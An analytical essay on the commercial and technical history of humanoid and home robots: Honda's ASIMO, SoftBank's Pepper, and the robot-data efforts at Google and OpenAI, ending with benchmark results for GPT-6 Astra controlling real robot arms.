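If the 48 kg ASIMO fell flat, its center of mass would drop about 0.65 m, releasing about 300 joules (48 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.65 m). A 10 kg weight dropped from three meters would hit the ground with the same energy. A child in the way would absorb only part of it, because the floor and the robot's own frame would take some, but even that part could do serious harm. If the center of mass of the much heavier P2 dropped 0.9 m, the fall would release about 1,850 joules.

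The simplest way to make a factory robot safe is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. A video from the mid-2000s shows an ASIMO climbing steps on stage, then buckling and falling.

Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO* describes how the company developed ways to absorb the impact when a robot bumps into a person. That did not answer a question its engineers kept asking: "What if there were children at the spot where our robot fell over?" Honda concluded that a fully autonomous two-legged robot that is safe around people even when it falls would need a long period of further research, as well as social agreement and new laws about living with robots.

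Honda reached this view after its ASIMOs had together taken more than 33.26 million steps and covered 7,907 km. At the first ASIMO's top speed of 1.6 km/h, that distance would take about 4,900 hours, or roughly 250 hours per robot if there were 20 robots and 50 hours if there were 100. The later, faster versions would have needed less time. That is not much walking for judging the risk of a rare accident, especially since much of it was on stages and routes that Honda's staff had prepared. Honda's account also gives no count of falls.

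### Why the demonstrations did not add up to autonomy

Each version of ASIMO looked more independent than the last, and in some ways it was. This table compares what each version could do with how it navigated.

| Version | New ability | How it found its way |
|---|---|---|
| P2, 1996 | Walked with its own computers and batteries | An operator clicked on a destination on a screen, and P2 calculated the steps |
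| ASIMO, 2000 | Changed direction smoothly | An operator used a workstation or a portable controller |
| ASIMO, 2001 | Started up in 4 minutes instead of 40 | Staff set a start, an end and points between them, and ASIMO corrected its position using marks along the route |
| ASIMO, 2002 | Recognized faces and gestures | It followed people or went where they pointed |
| ASIMO, 2005 | Ran at 6 km/h and carried trays | A control system ran complete reception and delivery tasks |
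| ASIMO, 2007 | Recharged itself and shared work with other ASIMOs | A network gave each task to the best-placed robot |
| ASIMO, 2011 | Ran at 9 km/h and opened a bottle | It predicted people's paths with the help of sensors set up in the space beforehand |

Honda offered the 2001 robot for hire and described its movement as "more autonomous" (Honda, 2001). The robot chose its own footsteps, but people had chosen the route. Honda made a bigger claim in 2011, when it said that ASIMO had gone from an "automatic machine" to an "autonomous machine" that could keep moving without an operator. Even then, its best method for avoiding people depended on equipment in the room, so it could work well in a lobby that Honda had fitted out but fail to navigate the building next door.

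The museum shows have the same limitation. By the end of 2021, ASIMO had given 15,466 demonstrations at Miraikan, more than 770 a year, to an estimated two million visitors. That is good evidence that the robot could repeat a routine reliably. But a show takes place on a familiar floor, with a planned sequence and staff nearby, so even after thousands of shows engineers would learn very little about how the robot would behave in an unfamiliar kitchen with a toy on the floor and a toddler coming through the door.

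Honda engineer Hirai wrote in 1999 that operating P3 took advanced knowledge and skills, and that the robot would have to make its own judgments before anyone could use it as easily as a laptop. He also warned that it would take a long time for a humanoid to do a job better than a person, and that choosing the wrong first jobs would lead to disappointment. In 2001 Hirose, another Honda engineer, told reporters that the company hoped to sell ASIMO once it could "fetch things you ask for".

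To fetch something for a person, a robot has to understand what the person wants, find it among other objects, get there without hitting anyone, pick it up and bring it back. By 2011 ASIMO could do versions of many of these steps in a demonstration. Honda later concluded that the remaining difficulty was getting the robot to understand a complicated human environment and decide for itself what to do.

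### What happened in 2018

On 28 June 2018 Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, reported that Honda had ended ASIMO and dissolved the team behind it. Honda denied dissolving the team, and its spokesman Hajime Kaneko told AFP that research into humanoid robots would continue, "but our future robots may not be named ASIMO" (*End of the line for ASIMO, Japan's famed robot?* (2018)). Honda also posted on Twitter that its humanoid research was continuing and invited people to see ASIMO at three places in Japan. Engadget reproduced the post in *Honda ends development of its bipedal Asimo robot* (2018), although that headline seemed to contradict it.

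Other reports differed. TNW's *Honda pulls the plug on its cute ASIMO humanoid robots* (2018) reported that Honda had officially announced the project was shutting down. Meyer's *Honda’s Trailblazing ASIMO Robot Is Walking Off Into the Sunset* (2018) said Honda was still developing two-legged robots but would drop the ASIMO name. The account that best fits the rest of the evidence came from the business newspaper Nikkei. According to Wang's *本田宣布停止开发机器人ASIMO 将转向实用型机器人* (2018), Nikkei reported that Honda had stopped work on the next ASIMO but that the humanoid team would continue its research.

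Honda therefore wound ASIMO down in stages. The last new generation appeared in 2011, followed only by a 2013 version with some added risk-avoidance functions. By June 2018 Honda had given up on a successor. The existing robots kept performing until the Miraikan shows ended on 31 March 2022.

### Why Honda stopped

Engadget and TNW both attributed the end of ASIMO to a lack of commercial use, and TNW added that the funding had dried up. The rental figures support the first explanation, but Honda had kept funding ASIMO for years knowing it was not a product. In 2014 Tetsuo Iwamura, an executive vice president, defended the robot as good marketing and a source of technology for vehicles. Edwin Merner of Atlantis Investment Research thought Honda should stop if it could not show a benefit within a few years. Mitsushige Akino of Ichiyoshi Asset Management did not expect a profit soon but saw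 no harm in the spending as long as Honda itself was profitable. Honda was still profitable in the year the program ended, so lack of sales alone does not explain the timing.

NHK suggested competition as a reason, pointing to Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, which could jump onto a high step and do a backflip. IEEE Spectrum found this plausible. Honda had long called ASIMO the world's most advanced humanoid, but by 2018 its standard show had gained little except a dance move called the dab. Losing that title matters more for a showcase than for a product, because people who need a robot for work do not care whether another one can do backflips. Atlas cannot be the whole reason, though. Honda had already gone seven years without a new generation of ASIMO, and rival robots had overtaken it only in the last year or so of that period.

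The other outside explanation is the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011. Critics asked why Japan's sophisticated robots, including ASIMO, could not help in the damaged plant. That November, when Honda presented the last major version of ASIMO, it also showed a remote-controlled arm on a self-propelled base. The arm could open and close valves among pipes in places too dangerous for people, and it used ASIMO's balance technology to keep its tip steady. Eight months is a short time to develop such a machine from scratch, so Honda may have adapted work it had already begun.

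Honda was developing a disaster robot based on ASIMO by 2013, used an experimental ASIMO for the research in 2015 and unveiled a prototype called E2-DR in October 2017. E2-DR was a humanoid with some recognizable ASIMO technology, but without the name or the friendly look. A disaster site suits a walking robot because it has stairs to climb and few bystanders who could be hurt if the robot falls. But disaster response is also the dangerous kind of work that Hirai had advised against as a starting point. IEEE Spectrum was more excited by E2-DR than it had ever been by ASIMO, although a prototype doesn't prove that the robot could do the job.

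In 2011, the year of both the arm and the last ASIMO, Honda also paired some of its robot researchers with car engineers to work on automated driving, hoping to use ASIMO's ability to recognize whether a pedestrian was about to cross the road. Honda was already moving people and ideas from the humanoid into other machines well before Atlas did a backflip.

Honda later said that it could not make a falling robot safe or a walking robot autonomous. That explanation matches what the company did next, although it is more flattering than having fallen behind a rival. Honda tested a guide robot at Tokyo's Narita airport that moved on balls and wheels, although its engineers had rejected wheels in 1986. It also ran tests that assumed a possible collision with a small child. Problems with safety and autonomy probably explain why Honda never found paying work for ASIMO beyond performing, which left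 the company with little reason to build another once the show began to look old.

### Separate hands, separate legs

Honda once planned a single humanoid that could do everything, but it now plans several robots, each for a particular purpose. Honda says on its current robotics pages that this is a way to be useful to people sooner. By 2018, some of ASIMO's technology had already gone into other machines, including a device that helps people with weak legs walk and a motorcycle that balances itself.

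Honda's work on hands continued in its avatar robots, which a person operates remotely. Many other companies give such robots a simple gripper. Honda's engineers, some of whom had worked on ASIMO, are building a multi-fingered hand because it matches the operator's own and is easier to control by instinct. The operator decides what to do, and AI helps with fine adjustments that are hard to make remotely, such as how firmly to grip. Yoshiike imagines doctors using these robots in emergencies and astronauts using them to work on the moon from a safe place.

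A remote operator supplies the judgment that ASIMO lacked, so Honda can offer something useful without first solving autonomy. But each robot needs a person's attention while it works. A household helper operated this way saves travel but not much labor, unless the AI can take over long stretches of the task.

In March 2022, Yoshiike estimated that the program's original aim, robots moving autonomously among people, would take 10 to 20 years or longer, which makes 2032 the earliest date. Honda republished the interview in April 2026 with the same words, so a reader who counts from then would get 2036 instead. Yoshiike also left open the possibility that the separate hands and legs could be recombined in one humanoid in the distant future.

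## Novelty and repeat use: SoftBank's Pepper and home robots

Honda never sold ASIMO, but SoftBank sold and rented out thousands of Peppers from 2015, so Pepper's history shows what happens when ordinary customers pay for a humanoid. Pepper moved on wheels, which avoided Honda's worries about falling. Early demand was strong, but the trouble became obvious three years later, when the first contracts ran out and customers had to decide whether they had used the robot enough to renew.

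### Buying Aldebaran

Bruno Maisonnier founded the French robot maker Aldebaran in 2005. Its first product was NAO, a small two-legged humanoid that universities bought for research and teaching. SoftBank first invested in the company in 2012, in a deal that Demaitre values at $100 million. By June 2014, when the two firms unveiled Pepper, SoftBank owned 78.5% of Aldebaran, which had more than 500 staff and over 5,000 NAOs in use in 70 countries, according to SoftBank.

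SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told the audience at Pepper's launch that people might remember the day centuries later, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Humanoid Robot Keeps Getting Fired From His Jobs* (2021). But a year later he expected no profit for the first four years, because Pepper cost much more to make than its sale price, TechCentral.ie's *Foxconn, Alibaba join SoftBank in global robotics push* (2015) reports. He hoped the robot would grow emotionally with its owners and become a real family member, so that they would not get bored of it. He also talked of hundreds of thousands or even millions of Peppers learning from one another through the cloud.

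The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba each paid 14.5 billion yen for 20% of SoftBank's robotics business, valuing the business at 72.5 billion yen, or about €515 million.

### The price and the fees

Pepper's advertised price was 198,000 yen, but SoftBank (2015) also charged 14,800 yen a month for the basic plan, which gave access to the app store, and 9,800 yen a month for insurance, both for 36 months. A buyer who took both paid 198,000 + 36 × 24,600 = 1,083,600 yen before tax, about five and a half times the advertised price.

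SoftBank (2015) rented the robot to businesses for 55,000 yen a month for 36 months, or 1.98 million yen in total. The businesses could not cancel early and had to return the robot at the end.

SoftBank lost money on the hardware and earned it back through the fees, so it needed customers to keep paying. The contracts lasted three years and Son expected no profit for four, so the plan probably relied on renewals as well as new customers.

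### How many Peppers SoftBank made

The first 1,000 robots sold out in a minute, according to Toyo Keizai's *Meet New Pepper*. SoftBank had delayed the general sale to fit a processor four times as fast. From July it made and sold more than 1,000 robots a month.

The most common figure for Pepper's total production, 27,000, comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, whose report ran as Taipei Times' *Softbank ceases Pepper production, cutting jobs*. Aldebaran's farewell video of June 2025 put production at 17,000, according to Robophilosophy's *The Aldebaran Story Comes to an End*. Demaitre gives 17,000 as the number of Peppers sold, not made. If that is right, both figures could be correct, and the other 10,000 might include robots that SoftBank kept for its own use, since it had planned to put one in each of its 3,700 phone shops in Japan. That is a guess, so it is safest to say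 that SoftBank made between 17,000 and 27,000 Peppers. Even the higher number is less than a fifth of AIBO's sales.

By either figure, production slowed long before it stopped. At 1,000 a month, the factory would have built 27,000 robots by about August 2017, but assembly continued until August 2020.

SoftBank told the public little about the production halt until reporters found out in June 2021. Its robotics spokeswoman then said there was "absolutely no change to our Pepper business", according to The Star's *Japan’s SoftBank says Pepper robot remains ‘alive’ and well* (2021). The company told AFP that unsold robots had piled up and that a rental service does not need many new units (ABS-CBN News' *Japan's SoftBank suspends production of chatty robot Pepper*). The stock did not sell out until 2024.

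### What Pepper did once it arrived

Pepper had 20 motors, a 10-inch tablet on its chest and about 200 apps at launch. Its designers programmed it to tell jokes, dance, hold basic conversations and estimate people's emotions from their faces and voices. The 2015 version also had simulated emotions, produced by software loosely modeled on human hormones. The software simulated happiness when someone praised Pepper and fear when the lights went down, and a display showed the robot's simulated mood in colors.

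Pepper's emotions were its main selling point, but engineers found that the robot switched between them too quickly and unnaturally (Hyuga and Alpeyev, 2021, *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions*). SoftBank executives recalled that people who met Pepper often asked whether it could vacuum. It could not, and in 2018 SoftBank introduced Whiz, a robot that only cleans floors.

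The Wall Street Journal traced several customers who gave Pepper up.

| Customer | Pepper's job | How it ended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissei Eco, a plastics maker with a funeral business | Chanting Buddhist scripture for mourners | Ended the lease | Kept breaking down in rehearsals |
| Ittokai, a nursing-home operator | Three robots led songs and exercises from 2016 | Stopped after three years | Residents lost interest; few exercise moves; mechanical faults |
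| Mizuho, a bank | Recommending financial products in a lobby from 2015 | Gone by July 2021 | None |
| Tsutsumu Ishikawa, a technology journalist | Companion at home | Sent back in 2018 | Could not recognize his family or hold a proper conversation |

Ittokai is the most useful case because its robots stayed for three years. Masataka Iida, an Ittokai executive, said people were excited at first but "lost interest sooner than expected". At around $900 a month each, the three robots would have cost nearly $100,000 over that time. Ishikawa spent at least $9,000 on his Pepper, which was supposed to remember his family even after a breakdown. When it came back from a repair, it greeted him with "Nice to meet you!"

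Nissei Eco complained about reliability, and a more entertaining robot that broke down as often would have lost that job too. Takayuki Furuta, a roboticist at the Chiba Institute of Technology, gave another explanation, that people expect human intelligence from something with a human shape. He thought an entertainment robot would do better if it looked like a dog or a stuffed animal.

### Why renewals matter more than first sales

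A customer can buy a robot for its novelty, but by the time the contract comes up for renewal, the robot is no longer new and the customer knows how often people used it.

*Whiz robot from SoftBank arrives as Pepper renewals lag* (Whitton, 2018) describes the best evidence on renewals, a survey by the Japanese publication Nikkei. In October 2018, as the first three-year business contracts were ending, 23 of 27 companies did not plan to renew. One executive said "the boom has gone". Others complained about the cost and the space Pepper took up in the lobby, or said cheap labor or a website could do the same job.

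If a share r of customers renews each time, the average customer stays for this long:

average stay = length of contract ÷ (1 − r)

With 4 of 27 customers renewing, r is about 0.15 and the average stay is 3 ÷ 0.85, or about three and a half years. To keep 1,000 robots rented out, SoftBank would have needed about 850 new customers every three years, after the excitement of the launch had passed. If 80% of customers had renewed, it would have needed only 200.

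The sample was only 27 companies, so even if Nikkei had picked them at random, the true renewal rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 6% to 32%. At 32%, companies would still keep Pepper for less than four and a half years on average. The survey also predates the pandemic, which emptied shops and offices in 2020 and might otherwise seem to explain why Pepper's stock piled up.

SoftBank later changed its terms in a way that fits this account. DRONE.jp reports that from February 2022 the company cut the minimum contract from three years to one and added a one-month plan for events, priced at 100,000 yen. Novelty is enough at an event because the audience is different each time, whereas in a nursing home the same people see the robot every day.

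Some nursing homes still use Pepper, though. About 500 in Japan were using it in 2018, although some workers found it difficult to set up, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). SoftBank began selling a version for care homes in November 2022, and its entry in the Association for Technical Aids' *介護向け人型ロボット「Pepper for Care」* claims more than 150 facilities. In SoftBank's own survey of users, all said it saved time and 78% said it improved care, but the survey presumably didn't include facilities that had given the robot up.

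### What field studies measured

Field studies have confirmed that humanoids attract attention. *From stopping to shopping* (Brengman, De Gauquier and colleagues, 2021) compared a humanoid with a tablet kiosk at a shop. Passers-by touched the humanoid's screen 26 times as often as the kiosk's, for almost 50% longer, and the shop made more sales with the humanoid. The experiment is good evidence that a humanoid draws people in on a first visit, but it does not show whether regular customers would keep using it or whether the extra sales would cover its cost over three years.

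*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* tested Pepper in care homes in England and Japan. It randomly assigned residents to a Pepper with software adapted to their culture, a Pepper with a more limited version of the software, or their usual care. The robot groups had up to 18 hours with Pepper over two weeks, and 33 residents finished the trial. Emotional wellbeing improved more in the two robot groups combined than in the usual-care group (p = 0.031). Physical health and loneliness did not change significantly.

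These results are encouraging, but they cover only two weeks, and the residents' excitement at Ittokai lasted well beyond that. The group without a robot had no other new activity, so an interesting visitor might have done as much good.

### Jibo and Anki

Two American home robots ended in similar ways, even though their makers were startups with no parent company. Jibo was a talking tabletop robot that cost about $900, and its maker raised around $70 million. Whitton attributes the company's failure in 2018 to high cost, no clear market and competition from cheap smart-home devices made by Amazon and Google. Owners could keep their robots, but the robots depended on the company's servers, and in 2019 the robots began telling owners that the servers would soon shut down.

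Anki sold far more robots, well over a million by its own count when it closed in spring 2019. Its small toy robots, Cozmo and Vector, cost a few hundred dollars at most. The company had raised around $200 million, but the last round of funding it needed fell through. Most of its income came from one-time robot sales, while it had to keep paying for staff and servers. Pepper's monthly fees were meant to solve that problem, but they only did so while customers kept paying.

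### How Aldebaran ran out of money

Aldebaran had lost around $100 million in three years when SoftBank transferred it to United Robotics Group (URG) in 2022, according to *Aldebaran Again* (Bartneck and Allan, 2022). SoftBank received 24.9% of URG, and the two podcasters inferred from press reports that no cash changed hands. When Bartneck asked about new versions of the robots, URG said it planned an upgraded NAO but that "for Pepper there is not any plan defined yet".

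Disputes inside SoftBank had already hurt Pepper. People in the business told Reuters about clashes between the French engineers and managers in Tokyo, and about the robot's limited functions and unreliable hardware. URG then tried a serving robot called Plato, which it rented out for $800 a month in competition with Chinese machines. Aldebaran still had an operating loss of about $29 million in 2023, and URG stopped funding it in 2024.

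The Paris commercial court put Aldebaran into receivership in February 2025, according to *Redressement judiciaire de la société AIdebaran Robotics* (Chikirou, 2025), a French member of parliament's written question to the government. Aldebaran planned to cut 72 of its 166 jobs. Chikirou blamed poor management and the sudden withdrawal of RAG-Stiftung, the German coal-industry foundation behind URG. Her question is a political document, but Demaitre also reports that the owner had stopped paying.

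Two possible buyers dropped out, and the court ruled again on 2 June. The robot reseller RobotLAB called the ruling judicial liquidation, in which a court closes a company and sells what is left. That fits the events better than Demaitre's description of it as receivership, because Aldebaran was already in receivership. Maxvision, a Chinese company, bought the main assets, although RobotLAB had said that a new firm would take over the technology and engineers (Robophilosophy's *NAO Robotics SA*). Maxvision intends to make the robots in China for uses including education, elderly care and border security, according to heise online's *Pepper and Nao rescued*.

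Weak repeat use explains why unsold Pepper robots piled up in 2020. The insolvency five years later also happened because the owner, much like Sony, would no longer cover the losses.

### The customers who stayed

NAO was on sale for 17 years. Aldebaran counted about 20,000 sales by 2025, mostly to universities and research institutes. That was four times the number of NAOs in use when SoftBank unveiled Pepper. In 2022, while Pepper's production was on hold, URG said it was increasing NAO production.

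Bartneck and Allan, who study how people interact with robots, explain that researchers chose NAO because it was fairly cheap, sturdy and easy to program. Researchers and teachers also had a reason to keep using it, since researchers write a new program for every experiment and teachers have a new class every year, whereas a nursing home runs out of exercise routines. Researchers used Pepper in experiments too, including the CARESSES trial.

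Some of them worked hard to keep the robots running. When NAO batteries sold out, Bartneck opened a battery pack to repair it himself. NAO's programming software also would not install on current Apple computers. Even so, 20,000 robots in 17 years is a market for a specialist company, and is much smaller than Son's figure of hundreds of thousands.

### Would better conversation have kept them?

Pepper's defenders reasonably argue that its body attracted people but its conversation disappointed them, and that large language models can now hold a conversation. RobotLAB already sells a version of NAO with ChatGPT. *Huggable integrated socially assistive robots*, a 2025 interview study of a robotic care doll called Maatje-pop, supports the view that poor conversation was a problem. Caregivers in rehabilitation were enthusiastic at first, but the doll kept repeating lines such as "nice that you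 pet my head", which sometimes bored or even agitated the patient.

The same language models also run on phones, however, so a robot has to offer something a phone does not. The most direct test is *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), which compared a robot with a chatbot. Both used a language model to lead people through therapy exercises for two weeks. The share of responses in which people were actively engaged rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot. The rise with the robot is the opposite of what happened with Pepper, but two weeks is a short time and the researchers had set the exercises.

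Outside such a program, people choose whether to come back. For *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues put a talking robot arm that makes coffee in a university building for 12 days. It used language models for conversation and kept a summary of each customer's earlier visits. It received 148 orders from 108 customers. At most 40 of those orders were repeats, so at least 68 customers (63%) ordered only once. The robot took a median of 13.5 orders a day when it made small talk and 8 when it talked only about the order. The team switched between the two styles about every two days, so differences between the days may explain part of the gap.

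RoboCafé also had a version of Ishikawa's problem. It identified returning customers by the email addresses they typed in, but this was so unreliable that the researchers had to watch the video to work out who had returned. A language model can make a robot's greeting sound natural, but the robot still has to identify the person.

Studies of robots in homes suggest that people keep using a robot when it helps with something they already want to do. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families soon stopped using the jokes and dances, but their use of the core activities declined less. In *Co-STAR* (2026), a robot led daily dementia therapy sessions in nine people's homes for a week. They completed 31 of 63 sessions. Two people lost interest and stopped, which accounted for only 7 of the 32 missed sessions. Others missed sessions because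 they struggled with the tablet or had family visiting. Four of the nine asked to keep the robot longer.

The highest usage figures come from families who already owned a robot. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) followed autistic children who had a consumer robot called Qrobot. Of the 19 families who kept using it during the 56-day study, 16 used it daily or almost daily and the other three used it four or five times a week, according to the parents and guardians. Families who had already stopped using their robot had little reason to join the study.

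None of these studies lasted longer than eight weeks, while Pepper's customers had three years to form an opinion of the robot. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, in which caregivers talked to a robot ten times over five weeks, acknowledges that five weeks may have been too short for the novelty to wear off.

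## Robot data and general AI models: Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI closed robot teams before they had a robot to sell, although both could hire almost any researcher they wanted. Unlike SoftBank, they didn't get to find out what customers thought of their robots. Google's first robot companies never had an agreed product, but from 2020 onward, much of the explanation is a shortage of robot data. An AI model can learn to write from text that is already online, but people have to produce almost every hour of robot experience on purpose.

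### Google's robot companies, 2013 to 2021

The eight companies Google bought in 2013 had little in common, with products ranging from walking robots, arms and wheels to Bot & Dolly's robotic camera rigs for film sets. Andy Rubin was supposed to turn them into a business, but he left Google in October 2014, less than a year after the purchases became public. At the end of 2015 Alphabet moved most of the group, but not Boston Dynamics, into its experimental lab, X.

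Schaft, the Japanese company in the group, had the best result. At the DARPA trials in Florida in December 2013, its robot scored 27 of a possible 32 points on eight disaster-response tasks, such as climbing a ladder, clearing rubble and closing valves. The runner-up scored 20. The robots had half an hour for each task and people guided them remotely, so the win was evidence of the robot's physical ability more than its ability to make decisions on its own. Schaft then withdrew from the 2015 final to work on a commercial product. It showed a new two-legged robot in Tokyo in 2016 but had not sold one when Alphabet closed the company in 2018.

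Bloomberg reported in March 2016 that Google had put Boston Dynamics up for sale because executives doubted it would have a marketable product within a few years. SoftBank bought it in 2017. Hyundai took control in 2021 in a deal that valued the company at $1.1 billion. Hyundai now plans to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid in car factories.

Alphabet made a profit of $19.5 billion in 2016 and could have paid for walking robots indefinitely, much as Honda did for 32 years. But Honda had one team working toward one machine, while Google had bought eight companies with different machines and within a year had lost the person who had a plan for them.

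### From Everyday Robots to Gemini Robotics

Everyday Robots had the clearer aim of getting a robot to learn chores. By late 2021 more than 100 prototypes were working in Google's offices, wiping tables and sorting trash. The robots also gave Google's AI researchers a fleet to experiment with, which turned out to matter more than the chores.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, begins with SayCan, a system Google researchers released in April 2022. It used a language model, an AI trained on text, to break a request into small steps. For example, to clean up a spill, the robot should get a rag and then go to the spill. The language model could not move the robot's arm, so other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into motion, which was the harder part.

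Google responded by collecting demonstrations. Over 17 months, people remotely steered 13 of the robots through about 130,000 short tasks, or roughly 20 per robot per day. In 2023 the researchers took a model that already understood images and text and trained it further on recordings of these tasks. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, which takes in a camera image and a written instruction and outputs numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. It did fairly well with objects and requests that were not in the recordings. The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second.

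RT-2 came out in July 2023, six months after Alphabet closed Everyday Robots but kept the team's recordings and researchers. Early in 2025 Google DeepMind moved from the RT series to Gemini Robotics, which is built on the company's main AI model, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). In November 2026 Google reported that Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, sorted metal brackets in Mercedes factories with a 96% success rate. One Gemini model tracked the work, and another, trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. Alphabet gave up building its own household or office robot but kept the research that it could use on other companies' machines.

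### The hand that solved a Rubik's Cube

One goal in OpenAI's 2016 research plan was a robot that could do basic housework, according to 宋 (2026) in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*. The company started with the hand, a difficult part of the body. In 2018 its Dactyl system learned to turn a block to a requested position with a five-fingered robot hand, and in October 2019 the same hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube.

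OpenAI trained the control software in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself toward the ones that earn a reward. Thousands of simulated hands can run at once without breaking. But no simulation matches real friction, weight and looseness exactly, so software that works on a simulated hand often fails on a real one.

To get around this, OpenAI kept changing the simulated world. Training began in one fixed version, and whenever the software did well enough, the system widened the range of cube sizes, weights, friction and other conditions. With enough variation, the software could adapt to the real hand as just another version. OpenAI put the total practice at about 13,000 years.

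In six of ten trials on the real hand, the software got far enough to undo a 15-turn scramble. In two, it managed the hardest scrambles, which take 26 turns. A separate algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and sensors inside the cube measured their positions, so the achievement was in the handling. The handling was impressive, and the hand kept going when researchers put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe.

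OpenAI ended this work in 2020, when it turned to fields where data was easier to get. Shao reports that its cofounder Wojciech Zaremba also saw other methods as a more efficient path to AGI. As 宋 explains, collecting robot data takes machines, space and staff, the machines break, and data from one robot hand may be of little use for another. The same year, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much more capable than its predecessors, mainly because it was larger and trained on more text. The company could estimate how much its models would improve with more spending on text, but it had no comparable estimate for robots.

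### How much robot data there is

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. People had already written this text for their own reasons, and a computer can copy it in bulk. By contrast, collecting an hour of robot data means running a purchased robot for an hour, usually with a person controlling it.

Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) gives the best available figures, although they come mostly from company heads. In early 2026 there were about 500,000 hours of high-quality recordings of robots and people handling real objects. Gao Jiyang, who runs the Chinese robot company Xinghaitu, estimates that a model needs 1 million to 10 million hours for a breakthrough. He based this on converting the amount of text used to train models like GPT into hours of physical experience.

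Nobody knows yet how much data is enough. Gao's estimate is only an analogy, and his company is collecting the data it says everyone needs. He also notes that a person spends about 100,000 waking hours in the physical world by age 18. That is a tenth of his lower figure, so either people are born with a great deal already in place or the number of hours is not the main constraint.

In January 2026, OpenAI had about 100 people recording robot data in three shifts in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). If each of them recorded for 2,000 hours a year with no pauses, the lab would produce 200,000 hours a year, reaching 1 million hours in five years and 10 million in fifty. Qianxun Intelligence, a Chinese company with more than 1,000 collectors, had only just passed 100,000 hours by the first quarter of 2026.

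Hours of robot data also differ in value. Zhu Xing, the head of Ant Lingbo Technology, told Gasgoo that much of the industry's data is repetitive, and other executives there wanted more recordings of failures. Data from one kind of robot also does not transfer fully to another. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model trained on around 20,000 hours of data from nine types of two-armed robot. Its developers still gave it 130 more demonstrations of each test task before evaluating it.

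### Ways around the shortage

After 2020, OpenAI invested in other companies' robots instead of building its own. It led a funding round for the Norwegian company 1X in 2023 and joined a $675 million round for the American startup Figure in February 2024. OpenAI was to supply AI models for Figure's humanoids, but Figure ended the arrangement a year later. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a company has to develop a robot's AI and hardware together. One practical explanation is that the robot company sees how each movement fails, the model company needs that information for the next round of training, and passing it between two companies is slow.

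OpenAI had meanwhile rebuilt its robotics team. Its San Francisco lab opened in February 2025 and relied on teleoperation. Workers used 3D-printed controllers to make robot arms do jobs such as folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster, while cameras recorded the work. One early task was putting a rubber duck in a cup. The lab grew more than fourfold within a year, and OpenAI planned a second one in Richmond, California.

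| Method | Where the experience comes from | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | People steer real robots | OpenAI's San Francisco lab | Every hour takes a person and a machine |
| Simulation | Software copies of the robot practice | OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand | Contact and friction differ from reality, and someone has to build each scene |
| Human video | Recordings of people, or models that generate video | OpenAI's early 2026 plan to build on Sora, its video generator | Video does not record force, and human hands are not robot hands |
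| General-purpose model | Text, images and code, with few or no robot recordings | GPT-6 Astra controlling an arm | Slow, expensive and weak at precise contact |

Simulation is the clearest evidence that more hours of data do not by themselves make a robot capable of many tasks. The cube hand trained for 13,000 simulated years, or about 114 million hours, which is more than 200 times the world's stock of real recordings in early 2026, and it could do only one task.

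Developers increasingly combine these methods. Nvidia's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, succeeded 40% of the time on average across 50 tasks it had not practiced on the robot being tested. After Nvidia added five demonstrations of each task (less than three minutes of recording) and half an hour of training on one graphics card, success rose to 95%. If that holds up in customers' factories, each new job will need little data, though developers will still need a large stock of general data first.

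### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a model for language, code and computer use. Within days, a member of its robotics staff connected the model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra used a camera to see and improved over several attempts. Earlier language models had mostly passed instructions to separate robot software, as in SayCan, whereas Astra could specify where the gripper should go.

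Nvidia researchers tested Astra on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly, and 74.8% with additional software that recorded its actions and checked the results. The best model built for robots scored 51.0%. Nvidia reports that rankings on RoboLab closely match those from a separate test on real robots, which makes the order of the models more credible. However, a model that succeeds 74.8% of the time in simulation may not succeed as often in a real kitchen.

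Astra did even better on tasks that depended on remembering what had happened earlier, such as how many times the robot had done something. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%), compared with 60.8% for the best trained robot model on the public ranking. People controlling the robot through a simpler set of commands had scored 90.5%.

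The scores depend heavily on the setup. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of difficult simulated tasks, mostly for two arms. Astra succeeded about 16% of the time in the most basic setup. It reached 81.9% with notes it had prepared from demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps helped because Astra often detected a failed grasp and tried again.

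The same research team also ran Astra on eight real robots, with no demonstrations and usually a one-hour limit per attempt. A person stood by with an emergency stop and judged the results.

| Task on real robots | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 | 18 |
| Turning, walking to a target and stopping (humanoid) | 3 | 3 |
| Picking up an object and dropping it in place (humanoid) | 2 | 3 |
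| Folding cloth (one type of arm) | 2 | 4 |
| Finding things around a room (wheeled robot) | 9 | 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 | 11 |

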